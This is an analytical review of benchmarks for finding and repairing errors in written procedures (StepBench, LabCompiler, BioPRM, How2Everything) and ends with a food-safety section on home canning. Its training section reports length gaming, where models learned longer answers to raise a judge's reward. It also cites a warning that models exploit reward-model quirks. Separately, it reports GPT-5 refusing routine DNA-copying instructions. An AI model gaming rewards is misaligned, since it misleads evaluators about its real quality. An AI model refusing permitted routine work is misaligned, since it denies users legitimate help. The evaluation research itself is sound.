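This kind of replacement differs from a wrong quantity. In the pickling recipe, the equivalent would be replacing "Bring the brine to a boil" with "Stir in the pectin" from a jam recipe. A model could catch that error by noticing that pectin has nothing to do with pickles, without knowing anything about safe acidity. The 66.5% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-5.6 Sol would notice 4% vinegar.

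A strong model misses a third of the foreign steps, but some of those may not be errors. wikiHow articles often give several methods for the same job, and Rahmani and colleagues treat each method as a separate procedure, so the most similar step in the category could be a sensible alternative. The references also contain errors, and a model that picks out one of these loses the point. Both problems lower the score a perfect checker could reach, though it's hard to say by how much.

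The detection and planning scores measure different things, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.5% on detection and 92.1% on its own plans don't show that it writes procedures better than it checks them. Only one answer counts as finding the replaced step, while a written plan can take any workable route and only has to satisfy a judge. Across all 14 model set-ups, the two scores tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but there are exceptions, so one score can't replace the other. Qwen3 4B, a small model, does better on detection (49.7%) than on its own plans (11.2%). A close relative of it scores almost the same on detection (49.9%) but gets 57.3% of its plans past the judge.

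Detection also varied with the position of the planted step. Gemini 3 Flash found it 77.0% of the time at the end of a procedure and 64.9% at the beginning. The gap was much larger for Qwen3 4B, at 59.7% and 27.2%. Gemini did better on long procedures, finding 80.3% of the planted steps when there were at least nine steps and 68.5% when there were four, but Qwen3 4B did worse on long ones. Rahmani and colleagues caution that the procedures in these groups differ in other ways too. Among the large categories, average detection was highest for food (72%) and for computers and electronics (70%), and lowest for personal care and style (53%).

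The missing-step task is easier than noticing an omission in practice, because the model is shown where the gap is and given four candidates to fill it, while a cook whose pickling recipe lacks step 7 sees no gap. However, the wrong candidates are closer to realistic errors than the replaced steps are, because one of the three is a near-miss that may have the same action with a different parameter.

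Every procedure in the replaced-step task has a replaced step, and the models are prompted to find it. The results therefore don't measure how often these models would object to a correct procedure.

### Naming and repairing four kinds of error

LabCompiler, the system that turns written biology protocols into laboratory work, came out the same month with a test that includes wrong values. Li and colleagues planted one error in each of 2,000 published protocols, 500 for each of four kinds of error. Automated checks confirmed that nothing else had changed, and biologists with doctorates reviewed 400 of the altered protocols.

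Each model gets two scores. Accuracy is the share of protocols for which it names the right kind of error. It doesn't have to identify the faulty step, and random guessing among the four kinds would be right a quarter of the time. For the repair score, two language models grade each corrected protocol, giving 2 points for a full repair, 1 for a partial repair and 0 for a failure. The score is the average grade, scaled to 100. A repair score of 39 could mean that 39% of the repairs were full and the rest failed, or that 78% were partial and the rest failed.

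| Planted error | Claude Opus 5: named (%) | Claude Opus 5: repair | GPT-5.6 Sol: named (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical step deleted | 78.4 | 38.9 | 79.6 | 39.0 |
| Instruction made vague | 47.4 | 25.3 | 48.2 | 26.8 |
| Parameter or reagent replaced | 79.4 | 61.2 | 72.6 | 52.6 |
| Steps made inconsistent | 54.4 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 55.3 |

Both models usually recognised that a step was missing, but their repairs were poor. This makes sense because a biologist may notice that a protocol goes straight from labelling cells to washing them but not know exactly how to stop the labelling reaction in between. A replaced value should be easier to repair because most of the correct step is still on the page.

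Vague instructions have the lowest repair scores, and the scoring may be part of the reason. One planted error replaces "Add 500 µl" of a buffer with "an appropriate amount". The original volume may be impossible to work out from the rest of the protocol, in which case the sensible response is to ask, but the rubric gives 0 points for an unresolved defect.

The planted errors can also be large, such as an incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C. A model that finds 79% of such errors might find far fewer if the temperature were off by three degrees.

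The judges' scores could be biased, since one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also being tested and the other, GPT-5.5, is related to GPT-5.6 Sol. Eight biologists rescored 30% of the responses without knowing which model had written them, and their average scores were within two points of the judges'. This makes serious bias unlikely, though the biologists and judges may still have disagreed on individual repairs.

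Models appear to do much better when they can choose from a list. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of protocol troubleshooting, GPT-5.6 Sol answers 83% of the questions correctly and human experts 79%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 80% on ProtocolQA but names only 50.8% of the errors planted by Li and colleagues. The questions and scoring differ, so these two figures aren't directly comparable. The test without options is still a better guide to how well a model would check a recipe, because a real recipe doesn't come with a list of possible errors.

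#### The diagnose, repair and verify loop

LabCompiler uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to repair protocols in a loop. The model first marks suspicious passages and proposes the smallest change that would fix them. A verification stage then compares the new version with the original to check that the repair fixes the fault, that the steps, materials and quantities are consistent, and that no valid content has been lost. If the repair fails, the model receives the objections and tries again, up to 12 times. If it still fails, the system marks the protocol as unresolved and doesn't send it to the laboratory machines.

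The loop is useful, but how much it helps depends on the kind of error. Li and colleagues compared the loop with a single pass by the same model in a trial on 400 protocols.

| Planted error | Repair score, one pass | Repair score, with loop |
|---|---|---|
| Critical step deleted | 38.1 | 39.8 |
| Instruction made vague | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| Parameter or reagent replaced | 44.3 | 53.4 |
| Steps made inconsistent | 53.2 | 63.6 |

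Rereading helps most with inconsistent steps, because the model can find the evidence in the protocol. It helps little with a deleted step, because the model has to know what belongs there. This fits the earlier distinction between slips and gaps in knowledge, since repetition can fix only the slips.

Li and colleagues gave LabCompiler a memory to supply knowledge. The system worked through 400 other protocols with planted errors, compared its repairs with the correct versions and recorded general troubleshooting lessons. With the memory then frozen for the test, average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 77.6% and the repair score from 46.9 to 54.0. Without the memory, LabCompiler was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5, which averaged 64.9% accuracy and a repair score of 45.4 with no loop.

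#### Natural errors

The memory was built from errors planted by the same rules as those in the test, so the system might have learned little more than how to recognise planted errors. Li and colleagues therefore also used 259 protocols with natural errors from iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition for student teams. Experts found the mistakes and wrote the corrections, and none of these protocols went into the memory.

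| System | Named (%) | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| LabCompiler without memory | 54.4 | 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with memory | 76.8 | 55.5 |

The memory helped more here than on planted errors, adding 22 points of accuracy instead of 11 and nearly 10 points of repair score instead of 7. This is good evidence that lessons from planted errors carry over to real ones. But the experts kept only protocols with one clear fault and a defensible correction, so the set leaves out the muddled cases. Also, people wrote these protocols, and students may not make the same mistakes as a language model.

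Like StepBench, both sets include only protocols that contain an error, so a system that also "repaired" flawless protocols would not be penalized. LabCompiler's rule that a repair must preserve valid content guards against needless changes, but the published tests don't show how well the rule works on protocols without errors.

### A model trained to score every step

Shao and colleagues do measure false alarms. Their test, also from October 2026, contains 2,649 biology protocols, about half of which are free of errors. Of the 11,701 steps, 1,342 are wrong. Their step verifier, BioPRM, applies to laboratory work the process reward model used in mathematics, with one important change in how it reads the text.

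BioPRM is built on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model that the researchers had already adapted to write protocols. Its input is the purpose of the experiment and the full list of steps. Each step is divided into an action, the objects involved and the parameters, and ends with a marker. At each marker, the network computes a list of 4,096 numbers, hᵢ, that represents the text up to that point.

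Llama processes text from left to right, so hᵢ contains nothing about later steps. This is a problem when a fault becomes apparent only from those steps. For example, if step 2 of the pickling recipe calls for eight jars, it looks fine until step 3 provides brine for only four. BioPRM therefore evaluates step i from the pair (hᵢ, g), where g is the list of numbers from the end of the final step and reflects the entire protocol.

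It has three outputs:

- For each step, the probability that the step is wrong.
- For each step, the most likely type of error if there is one. The types are action, object, parameter and state, where "state" means that the step relies on something that earlier steps haven't provided.
- For the protocol as a whole, the probability that it contains an error. BioPRM computes this from g alone and doesn't derive it from the step scores, so the two can disagree.

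In its first stage of training, BioPRM learns all three outputs together from 22,423 labelled protocols. Adding g turned out to be worthwhile. Without it, F1 for wrong steps fell from 76.4% to 73.2%. F1 is a single score for precision and recall together:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

(The score in ProcessBench also has the name F1, but it combines accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions.)

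#### Learning from matched pairs

The second stage adds 10,586 pairs of protocols that are identical except for one field in one step. One version is right and the other wrong, like two copies of the pickling recipe with 5% and 4% vinegar. Let d be the verifier's score for "wrong" minus its score for "correct" at the step that differs. The verifier should give the faulty version a higher d, so the training uses the difference between the two:

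Δ = d(faulty version) − d(correct version)

loss = ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

If d is 2 for the faulty version and −1 for the correct one, Δ is 3 and the loss is 0.05. If d is the same for both, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the two values are swapped, Δ is −3 and the loss is 3.05. Because the two protocols have the same topic, length and style, the verifier has to respond to the change itself to reduce this loss, and can't do so by learning that, say, long protocols are more often faulty.

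The loss enters the total with a weight of 0.1, and the ordinary training continues alongside it. BioPRM's F1 was 76.4% before the second stage and 76.9% after it, while a version that continued training without the pairs fell to 74.0%. The pairs therefore mostly prevented a decline from further training. Shao and colleagues ran each version only once, so the half-point gain could be chance.

#### Choosing a threshold

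BioPRM flags a step or a whole protocol only when the probability passes a threshold, which is about 76% for a step and 71% for a whole protocol. Shao and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on a separate set of protocols and kept them fixed for the test. In the example above, BioPRM would flag the step at d = 2, where the probability is 88%, but not at d = 1, where it is 73%.

F1 doesn't account for harm, so the threshold with the best F1 may not be the best one for someone following a procedure. A lower threshold would make sense for the strength of the vinegar, and a higher one for trimming the cucumbers.

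### BioPRM against prompted models

The table gives Shao and colleagues' single-step results in percent. VersaPRM is a step verifier trained on several other subjects, and the remaining baselines are prompted general models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 85.0 | 70.3 | 1.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 67.2 | 50.6 | 2.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-6-luna | 41.3 | 56.6 | 8.4 | 47.8 |
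| GLM-5.3-flash | 54.4 | 38.7 | 3.4 | 45.3 |
| Claude-sonnet-5 | 35.7 | 55.6 | 10.6 | 43.5 |
| VersaPRM | 32.5 | 51.0 | 13.7 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 14.7 |

Accuracy alone would have hidden most of these differences. A program that marked every step as correct would score 88.5%, slightly higher than GPT-6-luna.

The prompted models also classified each protocol as a whole. GPT-6-luna labeled 43% of the error-free protocols faulty and Claude-sonnet-5 labeled half, compared with 9% for BioPRM. Neither StepBench nor LabCompiler's test could have detected these false alarms.

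#### Missing answers

Shao and colleagues state that all the models were tested on the same set, but the published rates are not quite consistent with that. Precision, recall and the false positive rate together determine the share of steps that were wrong. This share is 11.5% for BioPRM, which matches the test set, but between 9.4% and 9.7% for the prompted models that the researchers accessed through online services.

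The likely explanation is that the scoring counted only valid responses from those models, as described in the appendix. It excluded any response other than the required digit. Wrong steps must have lost a larger share of their answers than correct steps. Even if GPT-6-luna gave a valid answer for every correct step, its rates imply that its score leaves out about a fifth of the wrong steps.

This affects the comparison because F1 falls when errors are rarer. If both models kept the same recall and false positive rate on the full set, GPT-6-luna's F1 would rise from 47.8% to about 51%, and Qwen3.8-flash-next's from 57.7% to about 59%. BioPRM would still be well ahead, unless the other models would have done unusually well on the steps they failed to answer.

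There are two other reasons to treat the gap with caution. Three of the prompted models are "flash" versions, a label that developers usually give to faster and cheaper models. The prompt also told the models to answer with one digit and no explanation, and they might have done better if they could have written out their reasoning. The results support the narrower claim that a small model with special training can beat much more general ones at finding errors like those it was trained on.

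#### Which errors BioPRM misses

When BioPRM must both flag the step and name the right type of error, its F1 is 84.6% for wrong actions, 71.9% for wrong objects, 66.1% for wrong parameters and 60.0% for state errors. Wrong parameters are the most common type in the test, and they include errors in the doses, times and concentrations that matter most for safety.

Recall is only 49% for state errors. One reason may be that the training data contain few of them, with just 198 matched pairs. A pair requires a change to a single field in the faulty step, and many state errors don't fit that pattern because the fault lies in how the step relates to earlier ones. Hospital teams have the same weakness with omitted doses.

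Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested BioPRM on short, structured protocols and not on natural errors. BioPRM accepts at most seven steps, so it couldn't check the eight-step pickling recipe. Only 32 of the test protocols have more than one error. The labels are another weakness, because language models created the faulty versions and proposed which steps were wrong. Two reviewers checked the protocols the team had collected, but nobody on the team reviewed those from SciRecipe, an existing dataset that LabCompiler's test also uses. The researchers made sure that no experimental question appears in both the training and test sets, but they didn't check whether the two sets contain protocols from the same source document.

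### Learning the planting method

A verifier trained and tested on errors from the same process can succeed by learning what a tampered protocol looks like instead of what makes a protocol wrong. One of Shao and colleagues' examples shows how easily this can happen. In a routine data-analysis procedure, a step aligned DNA reads with a draft assembly. The planted error replaced the reads with the draft assembly, so the step aligned the assembly with itself. A program that looks for repeated words could catch this error without any knowledge of biology.

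The jump from 14.7% for plain Llama to 76.9% for BioPRM fits either explanation, or a mixture of the two. The matched pairs don't show which is right, because they prevent shortcuts based on topic or length but not those based on the changed words. Results from other verifiers give some reason for concern. VersaPRM and the early verifiers in ProcessBench did poorly on material unlike their training data, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models are vulnerable to bias and to such mismatches. It adds that a model trained to score well with a process reward model can learn to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. A recipe writer trained against BioPRM might therefore learn to produce errors that BioPRM misses.

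The iGEM results are the best evidence to the contrary, since LabCompiler's lessons from planted errors did help with natural ones. But LabCompiler wrote those lessons down as general advice and kept its model unchanged, while BioPRM adjusted its weights to fit thousands of examples, so LabCompiler's success doesn't guarantee BioPRM's. A direct test would be to run BioPRM on the iGEM protocols, or to train it on errors planted in one way and test it on errors planted in another.

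Planted errors are most useful for comparisons in which everything else stays the same. Because researchers control the type and location of each error, they can show that models find replaced values more easily than contradictions, or that a verification loop does little to catch missing steps. No collection of natural errors is large or tidy enough to show this as clearly.

Planted errors are much less useful for predicting how many dangerous errors a check would catch in ordinary use. All three tests give a harmless slip the same weight as a deadly one. People also wrote the underlying procedures, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than random tampering. If a model writes 4% vinegar because it has learned that 4% is normal, it will probably accept 4% when it checks the recipe. If it has learned the correct figure, a planted 4% conflicts with that figure, so the model is more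 likely to catch it. Planted errors also can't show how often models make mistakes, because the researchers decide how many errors to plant. Measuring that requires examining procedures that models wrote themselves.

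## Scoring whole procedures with human and model judges

When a model writes a procedure, nobody knows in advance whether it has faults or where they are, so researchers need a way to judge whether it would work.

### Why word overlap is a poor score

The easiest method is to measure how much of the wording matches a reference procedure. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. A pickling recipe that wrongly calls for 4% vinegar shares 90 of its 91 words with the correct one, so it would score close to full marks. A safe recipe in different words would score much lower.

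Putting the steps in the wrong order hardly affects BLEU either, because most of the short runs of words it compares lie inside a single step. Geiger, Hartmann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Spatiotemporal Consistency in Automatically Generated Sewing Instructions*, had GPT-4o write instructions for 22 garments and then shuffled the steps at random. The average BLEU score fell from 0.127 to 0.126, although nobody could have sewn the garments from the shuffled text. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, fell from 0.881 to 0.878. Across 176 sets of instructions, neither score correlated significantly with the number of errors the researchers counted by hand.

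Geiger and colleagues propose turning a garment's assembly instructions into a tree that records which pieces the reader joins and in what order. Their score compares this tree with every valid way of assembling the garment and keeps the best match. The score fell from 0.512 to 0.272 when they shuffled the steps, and its correlation with the number of errors was −0.60. Someone has to specify all the valid orders, though, and there were 1,709 per garment on average. A similar tree for pickles would show that vinegar goes into the brine but not how strong the vinegar is.

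Scores that compare sequences of steps instead of words have similar problems. For *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), two surgeons wrote rules for the steps of a gastric bypass. The researchers then tested whether common scores could separate 191 plans that obeyed the rules from 199 that broke them. A score based on the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another accepted only 19% of the valid plans. A score based on relative order accepted 93% of the valid plans but caught only 11% of the plans with ordering errors.

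### From web pages to a test

How2Everything, which Chang and colleagues published in February 2026, scores a procedure by whether it would work. They started with 980,000 tutorial pages on 14 topics, including food, law and electronics. GPT-4.1 extracted a goal and a list of steps from each suitable page, and several filters removed weak results, leaving about 351,000 procedures. The test, How2Bench, has 7,000 procedures, 500 from each topic.

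Two of the clean-up rules matter for safety. One removed procedures that depend on a particular website, app or terminal, so the test doesn't measure how well models write install scripts. Under the other, GPT-4.1 chose a single branch wherever a page offered alternatives, and deleted warnings or rewrote them as positive actions. If a canning page had a warning against using vinegar below 5%, the warning could disappear from the reference, and a model could then omit it without penalty.

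Each model receives the goal, a list of materials and the number of steps in the reference, and has to write exactly that many short steps. This makes the answers easier to compare, but people rarely ask for a recipe this way.

An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, compares the answer with the reference and lists every critical failure it finds. The procedure passes if the list is empty. How2Score is the share of procedures that pass:

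Score(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ I[J(g, R, S*, Ŝ) = no failure]

D is the set of test items. For each item, g is the goal, R is the list of materials, S* is the reference procedure, and Ŝ is the model's procedure. J is the judge's verdict, and I is 1 if the verdict is "no failure" and 0 otherwise.

The apartment sale from the first section is one of the test items. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 worded their procedures differently from the reference, but both passed because the seller still waits for the co-owners' response period to end. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the wait and failed. The judge listed the missing wait and the premature sale as two failures, but they are the same mistake, so a score that counted failures would have penalised it twice.

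On the whole test, GPT-5 scored 68.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 64.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.1%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

### How well people agree

To check whether the definition of a critical failure was clear enough to use, Chang and colleagues had three people look for critical failures in the same 200 model-written procedures. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce:

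α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.593 for judgements of whether a procedure had a critical failure. About half the procedures failed, so two people guessing at random would disagree half the time. An alpha of 0.593 means that two annotators disagreed on about one procedure in five. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Chang and colleagues argue that near-perfect agreement is unrealistic when nobody can run the procedures and several methods may work, and that the score only needs to be stable enough to compare models. This is a fair defence of a ranking based on 7,000 procedures, because many individual misjudgements cancel out, but a weaker defence of a verdict on a single recipe.

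Agreement on where the first failure occurred was much lower, with an alpha of 0.307. One likely reason is that a fault doesn't always belong to one step. In the apartment sale, one annotator could mark the missing wait and another the signing. In the pickling recipe, where the jars and brine don't match, annotators could mark either one. This difficulty doesn't show up in tests with planted errors, because the researchers have already decided which step is wrong.

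In the pilots, alpha was only 0.273, and some annotators missed plain failures in fluently worded procedures. To reach 0.593, Chang and colleagues improved the training, with five examples of critical failures and six of acceptable variations, and used a short test to select the three best annotators. They also left out procedures that require specialist knowledge. Untrained readers would probably agree less often, and the result doesn't show how well experts would agree on a medication schedule.

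### How well model judges match people

Chang and colleagues tried five models as judges. GPT-5 did best, matching the majority of the three annotators in 83.0% of cases. They then trained How2Judge, a small open model, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts to make scoring cheaper and easier to reproduce. How2Judge matched the human majority in 80.5% of cases. Its published agreement rates imply these counts for the 200 procedures:

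| | People found a critical failure | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| How2Judge found a critical failure | 78 | 19 |
| How2Judge found none | 20 | 83 |

A majority of annotators found a critical failure in 20 of the 103 procedures that How2Judge passed. A pass lowered the chance of a critical failure from 49% to 19%.

Individual annotators agreed with the others in 84.7% to 88.5% of cases, so Chang and colleagues consider GPT-5 comparable to a single human annotator. That comparison applies only to everyday procedures, because the 200 examples excluded specialist ones, but How2Judge scores procedures in all 14 topics, including health, law and industrial work.

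### What made procedures fail

In a small review of failed procedures, Chang and colleagues found omitted actions, missing parameters, wrong values, unsafe or invalid actions, and steps that contradicted each other. They don't report how common each kind of error was.

How2Judge was inconsistent about vague instructions. For a routine laboratory method of copying DNA, Gemini 2.5 Pro said to run a program "optimized" for the task, and failed because it gave no temperatures or times. Claude Opus 4.5 passed, although its instruction to use "appropriate cycling conditions" was just as vague. The judge's prompt lists "appropriate value" as an example of wording that should count as a critical failure. GPT-5 declined to give instructions for the same task, which also counted as a failure. A refusal doesn't help the reader, but it can't directly injure anyone as a wrong dose can.

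Longer procedures failed more often. Chang and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for topic, the number of materials and the length of the answer relative to the reference. Each additional step cut the odds of passing by about 20% across seven models, and by 15% for GPT-5. If GPT-5 passed 75% of six-step procedures on some topic, this would imply a pass rate of about 52% for twelve steps, close to the 56% (0.75 × 0.75) expected if errors were independent. Some of the drop may have other causes, because goals that take more steps can also be harder in other ways.

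### Training on the score and length gaming

A score that a computer can calculate can also be used to train models. Chang and colleagues used one as a reward to train three small models by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers for each task, and training made the answers with higher rewards more likely. Scores rose by 10 to 13 points when the reward also included a penalty for departing from the reference's length.

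| Model | Score before training | After, with length penalty | After, without length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 67.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3 | 37.9 | Not tested |

Without the penalty, Qwen3 8B came within about a point of GPT-5, but its answers averaged 53% longer than the references. Chang and colleagues had already found that rewriting a procedure at greater length could raise its score even when they tried not to add information. They therefore consider the larger gains consistent with length gaming, in which a model learns to write longer answers because the judge scores them higher. Some of the extra text may have been useful, such as a missing cooking time. The published results include no human ratings of the longer answers, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from better procedures.

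The penalty works through a separate length reward. If r is the length of the answer divided by the length of the reference, an answer within 20% of the reference's length gets the full reward of 1. Outside that range, the reward is:

e^(−5 × (|r − 1| − 0.2) / 0.8)

An answer 53% longer than the reference would get only 0.13, losing nearly as much (0.87 points) as the one point it could gain by passing the judge. This penalty kept the average length close to that of the references.

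GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers written before and after training with the length penalty, and scored the later answers 7 to 11 points higher. This is good evidence that the models hadn't merely learned How2Judge's quirks. But the scores depended heavily on the judge. After training, Qwen3 8B passed 48.6% of the time with How2Judge, 41.4% with GPT-5 and 28.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of how many procedures would work.

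In a separate comparison, judges from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families ranked the leading models in the same order, so there was no sign that a judge's preference for its own family affected the ranking. But every judge used the same references, and models tend to share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### StepEval

Rahmani and colleagues used the same definition of a critical failure, and nearly the same prompt, for StepEval, the judge that produces StepBench's whole-procedure scores. They trained a small model on 82,000 of GPT-5's verdicts and checked it against three annotators on 200 model-written plans.

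| | How2Everything | StepEval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha on whether a procedure fails | 0.593 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5 matches the human majority | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| Small judge matches the human majority | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| One annotator matches the others | 84.7–88.5% | 87.2–90.5% |

The similar results suggest that the method works about equally well on wikiHow articles and on other web pages. For StepEval, the last row leaves out plans on which the other two annotators disagreed, so the human annotators were scored on an easier set than the model judges.

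The validation also casts doubt on the highest StepBench score. StepEval passed 84.8% of the plans that people passed and about 20% of those that people failed. If those rates held for every model, a model that wrote perfect plans would score only 84.8%, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%. Either StepEval passes a strong model's plans more readily, or the 200 examples give a poor estimate of its error rates.

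Rahmani and colleagues also tested the models on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026. After adjusting for topic and length, the share of valid plans was on average 16 percentage points lower than on the older procedures, although the ranking of the models changed little. The models may have seen some of the older articles during training, but the new set also differs in other ways, such as its shorter goal descriptions. Scores from either set are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a plan will work.

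### Faulty references and other valid methods

Both judges depend on the reference being right. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% of the How2Bench references, but it had also extracted and filtered them, so this was hardly an independent check. StepBench's references did worse when people checked them. Both judges' prompts describe the reference as "guaranteed to achieve the goal" and tell the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible. If a reference mistakenly called for 4% vinegar, the judges would pass a model that copied the mistake and might fail one that correctly wrote 5%.

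Chang and colleagues answer that the reference is meant to make verdicts more consistent, not to be a perfect solution. That works for comparing models, provided the bad references don't favour some models over others. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding more references and expert assessments.

A judge with only one reference may also reject other methods that work. To reduce this risk, Chang and colleagues made the goals more specific, listed the materials and gave the judge examples of acceptable variations, such as meditating on a chair instead of cross-legged on the floor. But one of the prompt's examples of a critical failure is a recipe that soaks red lentils for 30 minutes instead of eight hours, even though many cooks don't soak red lentils at all.

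Removing the reference doesn't solve the problem. In the surgical study, Li and colleagues gave model judges descriptions of the operation's phases and steps but no reference plan. Gemini 3 Pro accepted 99.5% of the valid plans but caught only 11% of those with ordering errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 80% of the ordering errors but rejected 38% of the valid plans. A GPT model wrongly accepted a plan in which the surgeon injected the leak-test dye before clamping the bowel, so the dye could have escaped and ruined the test. The plan included all the required steps, which was the model's stated reason for accepting it.

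### Failing the goal and doing harm

An error can be harmless and still count as a critical failure. One example in the judges' prompts is repeating a shampoo step in a treatment for head lice, which gets the same verdict as using vinegar too weak to prevent botulism.

The opposite case is more dangerous, as with the recipe that reaches its goal but has the cook lift jars from boiling water by hand. A judge might still flag that step, since Chang and colleagues found unsafe actions among the failures, but the prompt doesn't include a separate check for whether anyone could get hurt. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction in surgery, where a surgeon can complete an operation while breaking the safety rules. They score plans against those rules instead of completion.

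Chang and colleagues accept that their score can't guarantee that a procedure is correct, and say it shouldn't replace expert review or actual testing where safety is critical. They also planned to remove high-risk procedures before releasing the data, which reduces the risk of misuse but makes the public test less informative about the procedures in which errors matter most.

### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

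To fix a recipe, a cook needs to know which step is wrong, how serious the error is and what the step should be instead. A verdict of "failure" provides none of this, and it stays the same if the cook fixes the vinegar but still leaves the blossom ends on. How2Judge also describes each failure and links it to steps, which may be enough to point the cook to the vinegar. But the 80.5% agreement applies only to the overall verdict, and people agreed too little on where the failures were to provide a firm standard for checking the step numbers.

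A score with several parts gives more detail than a single overall score. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) scores laboratory protocols separately for the number of steps, the order of actions, and the match between objects and parameters. For the pickling recipe, a low parameter score would lead the cook to check the quantities. It wouldn't show which mismatches were dangerous, because each part still measures similarity to the reference.

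Rahmani and colleagues used a neater way to judge a single step when they tested models on writing the next one. They put the model's step into the reference procedure, left every other step unchanged and had StepEval judge the result. Any fault that StepEval correctly finds, including a conflict with a later step, must then come from the new step. The same method could test one suspicious step of a recipe if the cook already has a trustworthy version of the rest.

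## Recipes compared with food-safety limits

A judge that compares a recipe with a single reference has to decide which differences matter. For many food hazards, food scientists have already determined what matters, and government agencies publish the results as minimum temperatures, processing times and acidity levels. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) recommends cooking poultry to at least 74°C (165°F) and egg dishes to 71°C (160°F). These figures work like the critical limits in HACCP, so a checker can compare any chicken recipe with the poultry minimum without a reference recipe.

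Each limit holds only under certain conditions, though, and home canning has a lot of them.

### Canning green beans

Suppose someone cans plain green beans to keep in a cupboard all winter. Beans are a low-acid food, which in canning means a pH above 4.6. The bacterium that causes botulism lives in soil and forms spores that survive harsh conditions. Weisskirch (2026) explains in *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right* that the spores themselves are harmless. But a sealed jar of beans has the moisture, low acidity and lack of oxygen they need to grow. The bacteria then produce a toxin that can paralyse the breathing muscles, and the beans may still look, smell and taste normal.

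Boiling the jars isn't enough, because at sea level water boils at 100°C (212°F) and gets no hotter. The National Center for Home Food Preservation estimates that killing the spores at that temperature would take 7 to 11 hours, which would turn the beans to mush. A pressure canner, a heavy pot with a locking lid, traps the steam and so raises the boiling point. At 10 pounds per square inch above the surrounding air pressure, the water boils at about 115°C.

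Those 15 degrees make a big difference because the time needed to kill the spores falls roughly tenfold for every 10°C. The canning industry's usual minimum is the equivalent of 3 minutes at 121.1°C (250°F) at the coldest point in the food. At another temperature T, the equivalent time in minutes is:

t = 3 × 10^((121.1 − T)/10)

This comes to 386 minutes (nearly six and a half hours) at 100°C, but only 12 minutes at 115.2°C. Actual processing times are longer because the heat has to reach the middle of the jar.

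For green beans, the USDA's canning guide gives 20 minutes for pint jars and 25 minutes for quart jars. These times assume 10 pounds of pressure on a canner with a weighted gauge, at an altitude of no more than 1,000 feet. A recipe that gives 20 minutes for quart jars is therefore wrong, but a checker that searched the USDA table for "20 minutes" and ignored the jar size would pass it.

Altitude matters because the gauge shows only the pressure above that of the surrounding air, which is thinner in the mountains. At 6,000 feet, 10 pounds on the gauge gives about 111.4°C. By the formula, the beans would then need 28 minutes at their coldest point instead of 12. A recipe that is safe in Boston could therefore be dangerous in Denver if it doesn't mention altitude. USDA recommends 15 pounds on a weighted gauge anywhere above 1,000 feet.

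An omitted step can have the same effect as a wrong number. USDA tells cooks to let steam escape from the canner for 10 minutes before closing the vent, because trapped air lowers the temperature at any given pressure. If a model leaves this step out, the cook sees the right pressure for the right time, but the jars are too cool. Leaving the water out of the jars, which some people online recommend as "dry canning", is a similar mistake. Heat travels more slowly through jars without liquid, and Weisskirch notes that the tested times depend on the liquid.

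Cooks can avoid the pressure canner by pickling the beans. With enough vinegar, the pH falls below 4.6 and the spores can't grow, so boiling water only has to kill less hardy microbes. If the recipe halves the vinegar, the beans may become a low-acid food again. The heating step would then be inadequate too, because the boiling time for pickled beans would leave live spores in a jar where they can grow.

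Because so many of the values in a recipe affect one another, home cooks can't easily tell which changes are safe. Illinois Extension's *Credible Food Preservation Resources* advises them to use recipes that experts have tested in a laboratory, without changes or substitutions.

Eating a food for years without getting ill doesn't prove that a changed recipe is safe. From 2001 to 2017, the United States had a median of 19 laboratory-confirmed cases of foodborne botulism a year, and about 5% of patients died. Weisskirch argues that cases are rare because safe canning methods work, so a grandmother's fifty years without an accident may only mean that she was lucky. Online reviews have the same problem. In Gilbert's *Stirring Up Trouble*, an article about a Utah State University study, the dietetics professor Stacy Bevan says that many people, Bevan included, judge a recipe by its ratings and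 reviews. Reviews can help show whether the food tastes good, but hardly any reviewers will have eaten from a contaminated jar.

### Recipes that give no temperature

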